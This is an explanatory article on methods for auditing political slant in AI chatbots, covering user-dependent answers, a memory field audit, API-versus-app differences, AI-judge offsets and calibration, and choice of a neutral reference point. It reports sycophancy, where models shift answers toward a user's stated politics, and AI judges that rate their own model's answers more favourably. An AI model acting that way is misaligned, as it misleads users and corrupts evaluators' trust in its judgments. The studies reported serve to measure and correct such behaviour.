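The 75% figure is hard to interpret because a model may just be naming the answer it rates best and attributing that preference to the asker. The researchers treat these replies as evidence of behaviour and do not assume they reveal how the model reached its answer. In a separate test, the models rated the unnamed asker's politics at 3.9 on average, almost exactly the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

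The three ordinary askers in the table are the best test of the explanation. If the models leaned left to please a liberal researcher, much of the lean should have disappeared when the asker was a retiree or an "ordinary American". The distance went from 0.26 to 0.29 with these askers, and to 0.72 with the conservative. Two of the three openings still mentioned a survey, so the models may still have answered as if to a pollster. Törnberg and Schimmel add that any asker has some political associations, and they don't claim that the lean would vanish with a neutral one. On present evidence, the presumed auditor explains only a small part of the lean.

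The asymmetry may also be specific to their setup. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues varied the political slant of the question itself, for example by writing "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Compared with neutral survey questions, wording from the side that liberal users favour moved answers by 0.74 points, and wording from the other side moved them by 0.23. The larger movement here was therefore to the left. Changing only the loaded terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones.

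*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that GPT 5.4 mini's answers moved towards the user's view even when the user hadn't asked for one-sided text, but only within limits that depended on the model's own stance on the topic.

### A field audit with real accounts

ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations even when a question doesn't mention party. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes a Princeton team's audit of how much this matters. The audit covered 160 American users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent election questions through each participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

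Asking each question twice with memory and twice without it shows how much the answers vary by chance. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which answers used memory. Suppose the two answers with memory score 0 and −1, and the two without it both score −2. The gaps between an answer with memory and one without it are 2, 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.5. The gaps within each setting are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Subtracting this ordinary variation from 1.5 leaves an excess of 1.0 due to memory.

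The actual excess was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, a shift significant at the 5% level. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright endorsement, and the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

These shifts are far smaller than those in the experiment with stated askers, although the two studies used different scales. A sentence stating the user's party is a much stronger signal than scattered details from old conversations, and a long answer about Senate candidates is less likely to reverse completely than a single-letter answer. Because the design compares settings, a judge's constant lean cancels out, so the results depend less on the judges than they would in an ordinary audit.

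The results are preliminary, and the team says the numbers may change. Turning memory off doesn't make a user anonymous, because the chatbot can often still access the user's name and approximate location. The audit measures the effect of memory and may miss other personalization.

### The programming interface and the product

Most audits send prompts directly to a model through an application programming interface (API). Consumers use a website or app, where the company adds hidden instructions, search, memory and other features. The API and the consumer product can give different answers to the same question.

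Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface. They turned memory off and submitted the prompts within seconds of each other. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers agreed more often (96.9% against 94.8%). The API and chatbot rankings of the seven systems had an average correlation of only 0.52.

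On a test of sycophancy, the gap between the API and the chat interface was much larger for some systems. The test presents a personal dispute, then a version with the moral roles reversed, and counts how often the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse through the chat interface. An auditor who measured a chatbot's sycophancy through the API could therefore underestimate it.

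When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions to their API prompts, the average absolute gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning didn't close it either. Companies don't confirm that both routes lead to the same version of a model, so some of the gap may come from differences between models.

There is also no standard correction. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the ChatGPT app, while GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app. Neither study measured political slant, so the size of the gap for political questions is unknown. An API audit is still useful for a company that builds a product on the API, but anyone making a claim about ChatGPT should test at least a sample of the questions in the app.

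### One score or a profile

The auditor also has to decide which askers to include in the population of prompts. If answers vary with the asker, a single number can hide a lot. Suppose two models both score −0.20 with no stated asker:

| Stated asker | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Progressive | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| Conservative | +0.10 | −0.18 |

A conservative who uses model X gets right-leaning answers, and a progressive gets left-leaning ones. Model Y gives both much the same answers. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend reporting how answers change as well as where they start, as do Macmillan-Scott and colleagues.

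There is still a good case for a single default score. If 80% of users reveal nothing about their politics and the rest split equally, model X averages −0.175 and model Y averages −0.20, both close to their default scores. The small effects in the Princeton audit suggest that many real conversations are closer to the default than to those of the experiment's declared partisans. Röttger and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of general claims about a model's opinions, note that developers train chatbots to have default positions, so measuring those defaults has some meaning. A default score also comes closest to measuring what the new American contract clause calls "unsolicited ideological content", because the user hasn't asked for any slant.

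A fixed prompt also makes it easier to compare models and track them over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends putting the same questions to models daily or weekly to catch changes that companies don't announce. A profile would multiply the number of queries in each round, and auditors would have to agree on which askers to include.

The best compromise is probably to publish the default score with the gap between the scores for a conservative and a progressive asker. The gap is 0.35 for model X and 0.04 for model Y. The auditor should describe each asker in a plain sentence, such as "I'm a conservative Republican", so that the model doesn't treat the description as an instruction to role-play.

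## Scoring free text with human and AI judges

Free-text answers are more like what people get from a chatbot than quiz answers are, but human and AI judges make errors when scoring free text. An auditor can easily mistake some of these errors for slant in the model being tested.

### Turning answers into numbers

The simplest method is to give each answer a stance label, such as "left-leaning", "right-leaning" or "both". Labels are quick to apply and easy for a second person to check. But an answer that presents both sides and then endorses one gets the same label as an answer that endorses neither.

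Ratings also record how strong a slant is. On a seven-point scale like the one in the Princeton audit, from −3 (left) to +3 (right), a mild preference and a tirade get different scores. But two judges may mean different things by −2.

A rubric breaks the judgment into parts. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had judges score answers from 0 to 20 on ten traits, half liberal (such as egalitarianism) and half conservative (such as deference to authority). They then weighted and combined the scores into one number from −100 (right) to +100 (left), so the result depends on the choice of traits and weights.

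In a side-by-side comparison, the judge sees two answers at once. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs a request about a left-wing topic with the same type of request about a right-wing topic. The judge scores the difference in treatment from 0 to 2 and records which side it favours. The judge no longer has to know where the political centre is, but the method only works if the two topics deserve equal treatment. If a model is asked to assess two politicians and only one has a criminal conviction, accurate answers will look biased.

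Judges may also favour whichever answer comes first. Judging each pair in both orders cancels this preference. But *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that a preference for longer answers favours the same answer in both orders, so repeating the comparison does not remove it.

### Which judge errors cancel

Let $\theta_{mt}$ be the true position of model $m$'s answer on topic $t$. The rating from judge $k$ is

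$$Y_{mtk} = \theta_{mt} + c_k + g_{kt} + h_{km} + e$$

where $c_k$ is the judge's constant offset to one side, $g_{kt}$ is an extra offset on that topic, $h_{km}$ is an extra offset for that model, and $e$ is inconsistency between runs. Subtracting model B's rating from model A's on the same topic leaves

$$(\theta_{At} - \theta_{Bt}) + (h_{kA} - h_{kB}) + (e_A - e_B)$$

| Judge error | In one model's average | In the gap between two models |
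|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency between runs | Shrinks with more answers | Shrinks with more answers |
| Constant offset | Stays | Cancels |
| Offset that varies with topic | Mostly stays | Cancels if both models answer the same topics |
| Offset that varies with the model | Stays | Stays |

Suppose models A and B both have a true average of −0.50. The judge rates all answers 0.20 too far left, and rates A's a further 0.30 too far left because of their style. A scores −1.00 and B scores −0.70, so the auditor reports a gap of 0.30 between two models with the same slant.

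With labels, a constant error doesn't fully cancel when two models are compared. Suppose a judge correctly labels a share $s$ of the one-sided answers and wrongly labels a share $f$ of the others as one-sided. If the true share of one-sided answers is $p$, the observed share is $f + (s - f)p$. The observed gap between two models is then $(s - f)$ times the true gap, so with $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$, a true gap of 20 points appears as 17.

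If the judge's accuracy also differs between the two models, the gap can change sign. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a system's true pass rate rises by 2.0 points to 65%, but the judge is three points less likely to recognise a pass by the new version. With $s - f = 0.85$, the observed change is $0.85 \times 2.0 - 0.03 \times 65 = -0.25$ points.

### How large the errors are

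Essay marking gives the clearest measurements of constant offsets. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models each marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' average scores ranged from 189 points below the human reference scores to 30 points above. Yet all 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

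Inconsistency was a much smaller problem. Nine of the 12 judges reached the usual reliability target of 0.80 with a single call. Averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but no more accurate.

These judges were harsh or generous, which is different from leaning left or right. Evidence on political scoring is thinner, but it suggests that offsets vary with the topic. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), the stance scores from two AI judges correlated at 0.92 across 16,076 answers but at only 0.40 on gun control, though a correlation can also be low because the answers barely differ. The two judges gave matching labels least often on climate change, where they disagreed about whether stating the scientific consensus counts as taking a position.

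In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, one judge differed only slightly from the majority vote of three judges, by at most 0.04 on any topic, though that judge's own vote counted toward the majority vote.

Judge offsets that vary with the model being scored are the most worrying for a ranking of chatbots. Anthropic uses a Claude model to score Claude and its competitors for even-handedness. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the company rescored 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5, and that the results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite but empty, while Claude marked such pairs down. The two judges applied different standards of fairness, and the difference showed up only in some models' answers.

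Judges may also favour their own answers. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific tasks, measures this by taking the gap between a judge's scores for itself and for other models, then subtracting the same gap in the other judges' scores. In a political audit, suppose a judge rates its own model at −0.2 and the rest at −0.8, while the other judges give −0.5 and −0.7. Relative to the rest, the judge places its own model $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$ further right than the other judges do. The subtractions remove both the judge's constant offset and the model's real position.

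In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), 11 models marked each other's conversations about images, and all 11 favoured themselves. The average advantage was 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, but 12.9 for the weakest model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference on average once its statistical model allowed for differences between judges, which were large. An auditor should therefore measure each judge's self-preference rather than assume a standard correction.

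### A Rasch model for judges

Rasch models, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, put texts, questions and judges on one scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply one to hate speech. The log odds that judge $j$ gives text $n$ the rating $k$ and not the next one down, on question $i$, are

$$\log\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \mu_{ij} - \tau_k$$

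Here $\theta_n$ is how hateful the text is, $\delta_i$ is how much hatefulness the question requires, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold between the two ratings. The judge's severity is $\alpha_j$, and a more severe judge requires a more hateful text before giving a high rating. The interaction $\mu_{ij}$ is that judge's extra severity on that question.

The human data come from 11,143 people who rated 50,070 comments on ten questions, ranging from the comment's sentiment to whether it calls for genocide. Nine language models then rated 70 of the comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the values of the comments and questions at the human estimates, which put the models' ratings on the human scale.

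All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. The models also differed from each other in severity, with Llama 3.3 70B at −1.27 and GPT-5.4 at −0.18, so Llama's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings were about three times GPT-5.4's ($e^{1.09} \approx 3$).

Of the 90 interactions between models and questions, 30 were statistically significant, several times more than chance would produce. Every model was more likely to answer yes to the general question about hate speech than its overall severity predicted, and most were less likely to answer yes to the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. About 65% of people found one comment dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models.

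The models' severity also depended on whom a comment targeted. Across 5,990 comments, 82 of 126 interactions between models and target groups were significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than expected, while comments about gay people generally had to be worse to get the same rating. The political equivalent would be a judge that scores the same criticism differently depending on which party it targets.

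The equation and the tests carry over to political audits, but the estimates don't. A hate speech scale runs from none to a lot, so a judge's severity means strictness. On a left-right scale, severity means a political lean. A judge with a high $\alpha$ needs a more right-wing text before giving a right-wing rating, and so places everything too far left. The people who anchor the scale would then matter more, because their politics could shift its zero point.

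A judge may also avoid both ends of a left-right scale, scoring left-wing texts too far right and right-wing texts too far left. A single severity value can't describe these opposite errors. Sunkavalli found similar compression in two of four sets of English essays, where all 11 judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. The compression was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth. A judge that compresses the scale needs a correction for that as well as for its offset.

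### When a rating hits the end of the scale

When ratings reach the end of a scale, a judge's constant offset can look like favouritism. Suppose a judge reads every text as 1 point further left than it is, on a scale from −3 to +3. Model A's answers are all truly at 0, and the judge gives them −1. Half of model B's answers are truly at −2 and half at −3. The judge gives all of them −3 because the scale has no −4, so model B's average shifts left by only half a point, compared with 1 point for model A.

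| | True average | Judge's average | Apparent offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Model B | −2.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 |

The judge seems to score B more leniently than A by half a point, although the underlying offset is the same for both. The gap between the models also shrinks from 2.5 to 2.0. Collecting more answers of the same kind would only make this false interaction look more certain.

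A related problem affected *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions. One of its two judges rarely gave the lowest score, 0. This raised the scores of the most restrained models in the control condition, and the measured effect became negative for two Claude models. The judges ranked the chatbots almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98) but agreed on only 14 of 24 significance tests in one group.

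To catch such artefacts, the auditor should report how many ratings fall at each end of the scale and check whether an apparent interaction remains among texts rated near the middle. A Rasch model helps because it treats ratings as ordered categories, so a constant offset on the log-odds scale has less effect near the ends. But it can't recover differences between texts that were all rated −3. The auditor can also compare rankings, which don't depend on how generously each judge uses the points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks outside judges give it.

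### Do AI judges lean?

Khetan and Khetan tested their three judges, Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three control texts. On their scale, where positive means left, the left-wing text averaged +50.1, the right-wing text −62.3 and the balanced text +15.5.

Two ways to estimate the judges' offset from these numbers disagree on its direction. If the balanced text was truly balanced, the judges place texts 15.5 points too far left. If the left-wing and right-wing texts were equally strong, the offset is the midpoint of their scores, $(50.1 - 62.3)/2 = -6.1$, meaning the judges place texts 6.1 points too far right. GPT's score of 29.1 in the main test would become 13.6 with the first correction and 35.2 with the second. Seven of the eight models lean left with either correction, but three texts are too few to determine by how much.

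Khetan and Khetan picked those judges because the study's early results placed them furthest right, furthest left and roughly in the center. Averaging their scores removes the offset only if the judges' errors average zero, an assumption that failed for Australian pollsters. The method also assumes that a model that gives left-wing answers judges other texts with a left-wing offset, which nobody has shown.

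Several studies have compared AI judges with people:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* | Average of three AI judges with average of three people, 100 answers | Correlation 0.63 |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | People with each other, 200 answers | Correlation 0.77 |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | AI judges with each other, same answers | Correlation 0.79 |

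*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compared a calibrated AI judge with the consensus of human experts. The judge scored 0.86 for neutrality and 0.79 for political lean on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The experts agreed only moderately with one another about lean (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

None of these figures rules out a lean in the judge, since correlations can't detect an offset and people who share the judge's politics won't notice it. Separate comparisons with Democratic and Republican raters would be much more informative, but they are hard to find. Stanford's business school quotes Andrew Hall, who worked on a survey of how some 10,000 Americans perceive slant in AI answers, as saying that AI can't yet predict those perceptions accurately.

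Adding AI judges won't help much if they make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, five judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and ten to about 1.6. Contreras found an example of a shared error. AI judges' ratings of how models behaved tended to match the models' descriptions of themselves, whereas human ratings of the same text did not. The AI judges' ratings of wordiness also correlated much more strongly with length (0.87) than people's did (0.44). Checking whether the AI judges agreed with each other would not have revealed either problem.

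### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking grades the answers on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
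- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to engage without good reason

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. In October 2026 the page still showed the original text and results.

The rubric covers things that a left-right rating misses, such as contempt for the user, but its overall score doesn't show whether a model leans left or right. A model that slants every answer slightly left and a model that alternates between left and right can both score 0.10. OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones, which may reflect the model's politics or just stronger wording in the liberal prompts.

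It is also unclear what score an unbiased answer would get. OpenAI wrote example answers to illustrate objectivity, and even these don't score zero. Without their average score, a reader can't tell how much of GPT-4o's score of 0.107 is due to bias and how much to the grader's strictness. The grader is also one of the models being tested, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often it agrees with outside raters.

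OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias, but most conversations aren't political. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could show bias and the estimate would still hold.

### The Washington Post test

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes how the Post scored its test. The questions came from the survey Hall worked on, and the prompt limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter labelled each answer by hand. The Post then asked every question five times and used gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, to label those answers. The model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

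That check is good evidence that the labels were consistent, but it does little to rule out an offset, because the reporter and the model could draw the line between "left" and "both" in the same wrong place. The labels also don't record how strongly an answer leans or what conclusion it reaches. OpenAI and Google told the Post that they couldn't reproduce its findings, and Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect normal use.

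*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test under other conditions. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

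The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This criterion excludes, for example, a question about conquering territory for its resources. The percentages are consistent with 19 of the 30 questions remaining, each asked five times, so the 15.8% is based on a small set.

The LessWrong author then had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 rescore the answers by a stricter standard, counting any preference for the left even when both sides appeared. By that standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions leaned left, as did 29.5% of Claude's. Under the looser rule, 15.8% of the same GPT-5.5 answers leaned left. The Post's labels overstate how often GPT-5.5 leaves out the right under ordinary conditions, but they would also miss most of its milder preferences for the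 left.

The new judges came from the same two companies as the models they scored, but the author checked them against the Post's own labels (178 of 180 matched for GPT-5.6 Sol), against each other and against a manual sample. Most of the disagreements between judges arose because Fable 5 labelled answers "both" if they mentioned right-leaning ideas without giving them much credence.

### Calibrating a judge

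Researchers can begin calibrating a judge with pairs of texts that argue the left-wing and right-wing sides of one issue with equal strength, length and tone. An unbiased judge's two ratings should average zero. If the judge rates a pair −2.3 and +1.7, the offset is $(-2.3 + 1.7)/2 = -0.3$. Pairs on many topics show whether the offset varies by topic. Before researchers use the pairs, a panel of people from both parties should confirm that the two sides are equally strong. Khetan and Khetan's three control texts do not establish this.

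The worked examples in a judge's prompt need to be balanced too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that when most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate for answers about videos was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's. An equal surplus of rejections had no such effect, so auditors shouldn't assume that opposite imbalances cancel out.

Reversing the scale is another easy test. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) compares the effect of reversal with the judge's ordinary variation between runs. If a judge tends to add 0.2 to any score, it gives a text with a true score of +1 a 1.2 when positive means right. When positive means left, it gives the same text −0.8, which converts back to +0.8. The average of 1.2 and 0.8 is the true score, and half their difference is the judge's bias toward higher numbers.

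The auditor should also hide the name of the model that wrote each answer, including any mention within the text. *K-Bench* cautions that this leaves the writing style visible. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of international conflicts, also masked the countries' names for some answers, which barely changed the scores. It used a judge from a developer whose models it didn't test, a second judge from another company, and two people who rated 50 pairs without seeing the AI scores.

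*CompanionBench* (2026) points out that when judges come from several developers, dropping each judge's ratings of its own company's models creates a new error. Suppose three judges have offsets of −0.3, 0 and +0.3. A model that loses the first judge's ratings gets an average offset of +0.15, and a model that loses the third judge's ratings gets −0.15, so two identical models end up 0.30 apart. The auditor can avoid this by estimating each judge's offset and subtracting it before averaging.

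Artificial texts won't show how a judge reacts to a real model's style, so people also need to rate a random sample of that model's answers. Suppose the judge's scores for 60 answers average −0.70, while Democratic raters average −0.30 and Republican raters −0.60. Weighting the parties equally gives a human average of −0.45, so the judge's offset is −0.25. With only Democratic raters, the offset would have been −0.40, and with only Republican raters, −0.10.

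If the difference between judge and panel has a standard deviation of 0.80 from answer to answer, the offset has a standard error of $0.80/\sqrt{60} = 0.103$. Say the model's average in the full audit is −0.60, with an independent standard error of 0.10. The corrected score is

$$-0.60 - (-0.25) = -0.35, \qquad SE = \sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.103^2} \approx 0.144$$

The 95% interval shifts from [−0.80, −0.40] to [−0.63, −0.07], so the model still leans left, but less clearly. Scoring thousands more answers with the AI judge would not reduce the standard error below 0.103. Halving that minimum would take 240 human-rated answers. If the raters represent a larger public, differences between them add further uncertainty.

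This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends over testing raw judge scores. In Arawjo's simulations, for many numeric measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when people and the AI judge agreed almost perfectly. A likely reason is that a very consistent judge makes even a small bias towards one group statistically significant. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels and considers a judge worth using if its squared correlation with people is at least 0.4. The sycophancy study falls just short, because its correlation of 0.63 gives a square of 0.397.

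To compare two models, the auditor needs human ratings of answers from both, because a correction estimated on one model won't remove an offset specific to the other. With 60 ratings per model and the same spread, the correction to the gap between the models has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.103 \approx 0.146$.

Calibration reduces a judge's errors but doesn't remove them all. In Sunkavalli's data, correcting each judge's average with 100 human-marked essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and ten essays were enough for most of that reduction. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about individual essays, which matters less for an average over many answers. The correction also has to be redone when the judge changes. Scores fell by 133 points between two versions of Claude Sonnet, and re-marking the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the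 five version changes in the study.

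## Choosing the reference standard for zero slant

A well-calibrated judge can place a model's answers accurately from left to right, but the auditor still has to choose which point on the scale counts as zero. The auditor can't infer that point from the answers, because the reference standard $R$ and the slant $S$ enter every score only as a sum. Pollsters can use an election result as their zero, but auditors have no equivalent.

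Suppose a model answers four questions on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and the auditor compares it with three possible standards:

| Question | Model | Average voter | Midpoint of the two main parties | Average of other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Immigration | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Policing | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Carbon tax | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
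| Average | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Slant of the model | | −0.20 (left) | 0.00 (neutral) | +0.25 (right) |

A model can be left of the voters, level with the midpoint between the parties and right of the other models at the same time. A larger audit would measure each of these positions more precisely, but it would not settle which standard to use. It is a mistake to report that the model "is neutral" or "leans left" without naming the standard.

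### Distance from voters

Surveys record real people's answers to the same questions that the auditor gives the model. Zero can then be the average voter, or the point equally far from the supporters of each main party. Törnberg and Schimmel measured distance from each party's supporters with the Wasserstein distance. For a question with $K$ ordered answers it is

$$W = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_{model}(k) - F_{party}(k)\right|$$

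where $F(k)$ is the share of answers at or below option $k$. Here are some invented answers to a question about a left-wing policy:

| | Strongly oppose | Oppose | Support | Strongly support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Republicans | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model A, over many runs | 0% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Model B, over many runs | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The running totals for the first three options are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.70 for Democrats, and 0, 0.20 and 0.80 for model A. Each pair differs by 0.10, so the distance is 0.30/3 = 0.10. The Republican totals are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, which gives a distance from model A of 1.00/3 ≈ 0.33. Model A is closer to the Democrats by 0.23.

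Model B has the same average answer as model A, but its distances are 0.23 from Democrats and 0.40 from Republicans. It looks further from both parties only because its answers never vary, as is also true of many models at temperature zero. A randomly chosen Democrat would be 0.34 from the Democrats as a group, on average, so a distance of 0.23 is not large by human standards. Auditors should therefore publish the average answer next to the distance.

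The point equally far from both parties differs from the centre of the electorate when one party has more voters. If 60% of voters are Democrats and 40% are Republicans, a model that reproduced the electorate's answers exactly would be closer to the Democrats.

Measured slant also depends on which people the auditor picks as the reference. Aldahoul and colleagues compared models with surveyed voters, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. All 41 models in the voter comparison were on the Democratic side, and even the most conservative were left of the average woman. In the comparison with Congress, the models spread across nearly the whole gap between the parties on the main partisan dimension. Most models agreed about equally often with justices appointed by Democrats and those appointed by Republicans.

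The different standards probably explain only part of this, because the questions and the role assigned in the prompt changed too. Equal agreement with both groups of justices is weak evidence of moderation, since the court decides many cases unanimously. When the researchers placed models and justices on a single scale, every model was to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy.

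A change in a model's position is the same whichever point counts as neutral. The same researchers gave the 2022 survey questions to three models before and after chatbot training. The training moved them 1.0 to 3.4 points to the left, on a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. The claim that the models started near the centre is less secure, because their answers before chatbot training were a near-even mix of liberal and conservative positions, which random answers would also produce.

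### Distance from parties

Parties vote on far more questions than any survey includes. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions, with the votes of 9 to 15 parties in each country. They removed each motion's persuasive preamble, leaving only the proposed action, and asked each model to vote on it. The models, mostly small and now dated, agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservatives and the populist right.

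Agreement rates can show a political slant when a model simply tends to vote in favour. Suppose a left-wing opposition party votes for 80% of motions and a right-wing governing party for 40%. A model that votes for everything will agree with the left-wing party twice as often, whatever the motions propose. The auditor can guard against this by comparing each agreement rate with the rate expected if the model cast the same number of votes in favour on randomly chosen motions.

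Chen, Burakowski and colleagues also placed the models on the economic and cultural axes that political scientists use to rate European parties in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. They fitted a regression that predicts parties' ratings from their votes, then applied it to the models' votes. The cultural axis runs from 0 (progressive) to 10 (traditional). In the Netherlands, the regression placed the models at about 5 to 6 on this axis, even though they agreed strongly with progressive parties that score about 1 to 2.

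The same votes therefore look left-wing by one method and culturally centrist by the other. Random votes may explain some of the difference. Because the regression is linear, it will place a model that votes at random on half the motions, on average, halfway between the position its other votes imply and the position of a model that votes at random on all of them. This explanation fits the small models, which often voted with low confidence, better than the two GPT models, which nearly always voted with high confidence.

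The Swedish study *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, led by Chalmers University of Technology, compares political parties' positions with the texts that models write. Six models produced about 148,000 texts on 107 proposals, and an AI judge scored each text from −2 (only against the proposal) to +2 (only for it). The eight parliamentary parties' positions on 97 of the proposals came from voting advice applications, with each position given as −2, −1, +1 or +2.

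On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against. Its average is

$$\frac{2(11) + 1 - 17 - 2(20)}{74} \approx -0.46$$

The Liberals' position is −1, so Grok's distance from them is 0.54. Its distance from the conservative Moderates, at −2, is 1.54.

The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, with average distances of 1.45 to 1.52 over the 97 proposals. Other parties were almost as close, and after correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Grok was practically as close to the Moderates as to the Social Democrats. The university's press release is headlined *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

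The distances are poor evidence for that headline. A balanced text scores 0, but no party can have a position of 0, because the applications give parties no neutral option. A model that wrote only balanced texts would be 1 point from every mild party position and 2 points from every strong one. Its nearest party would be the one with the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics. All 48 distances in the study lie between 1.45 and 1.92, within the range such a model could produce. This problem matters most for GPT, which wrote mainly balanced texts.

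### What readers perceive

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let readers set the zero point. They asked 24 models questions on 30 political topics and collected about 180,000 judgments of the answers from 10,007 Americans. An answer scores zero if readers, on average, see no slant in it. Readers saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models. In one widely used model, they saw it on 24 of the 30 topics.

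According to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Republicans saw a left-wing slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. The Democrats' ratings are more informative because Republican irritation can't explain them. If people treat their own views as neutral, Democrats should see a left-wing slant only in answers to the left of their own position, though some may instead have recognised that an answer favoured their side.

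A model can also reach zero measured slant by changing its tone. When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers saw less slant, and the answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex". A model could use such words in every answer and still recommend the left-wing policy every time. Hall acknowledges another weakness, which is that readers may see slant in an accurate answer. The researchers limited this problem by choosing topics that depend mainly on values, such as the death penalty, so their results don't show how readers would rate answers about disputed facts.

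### Equal treatment of mirrored requests

An auditor can avoid locating the political centre by testing whether a model treats opposite requests alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, such as requests about the Democrats' and the Republicans' healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores for even-handedness were:

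| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
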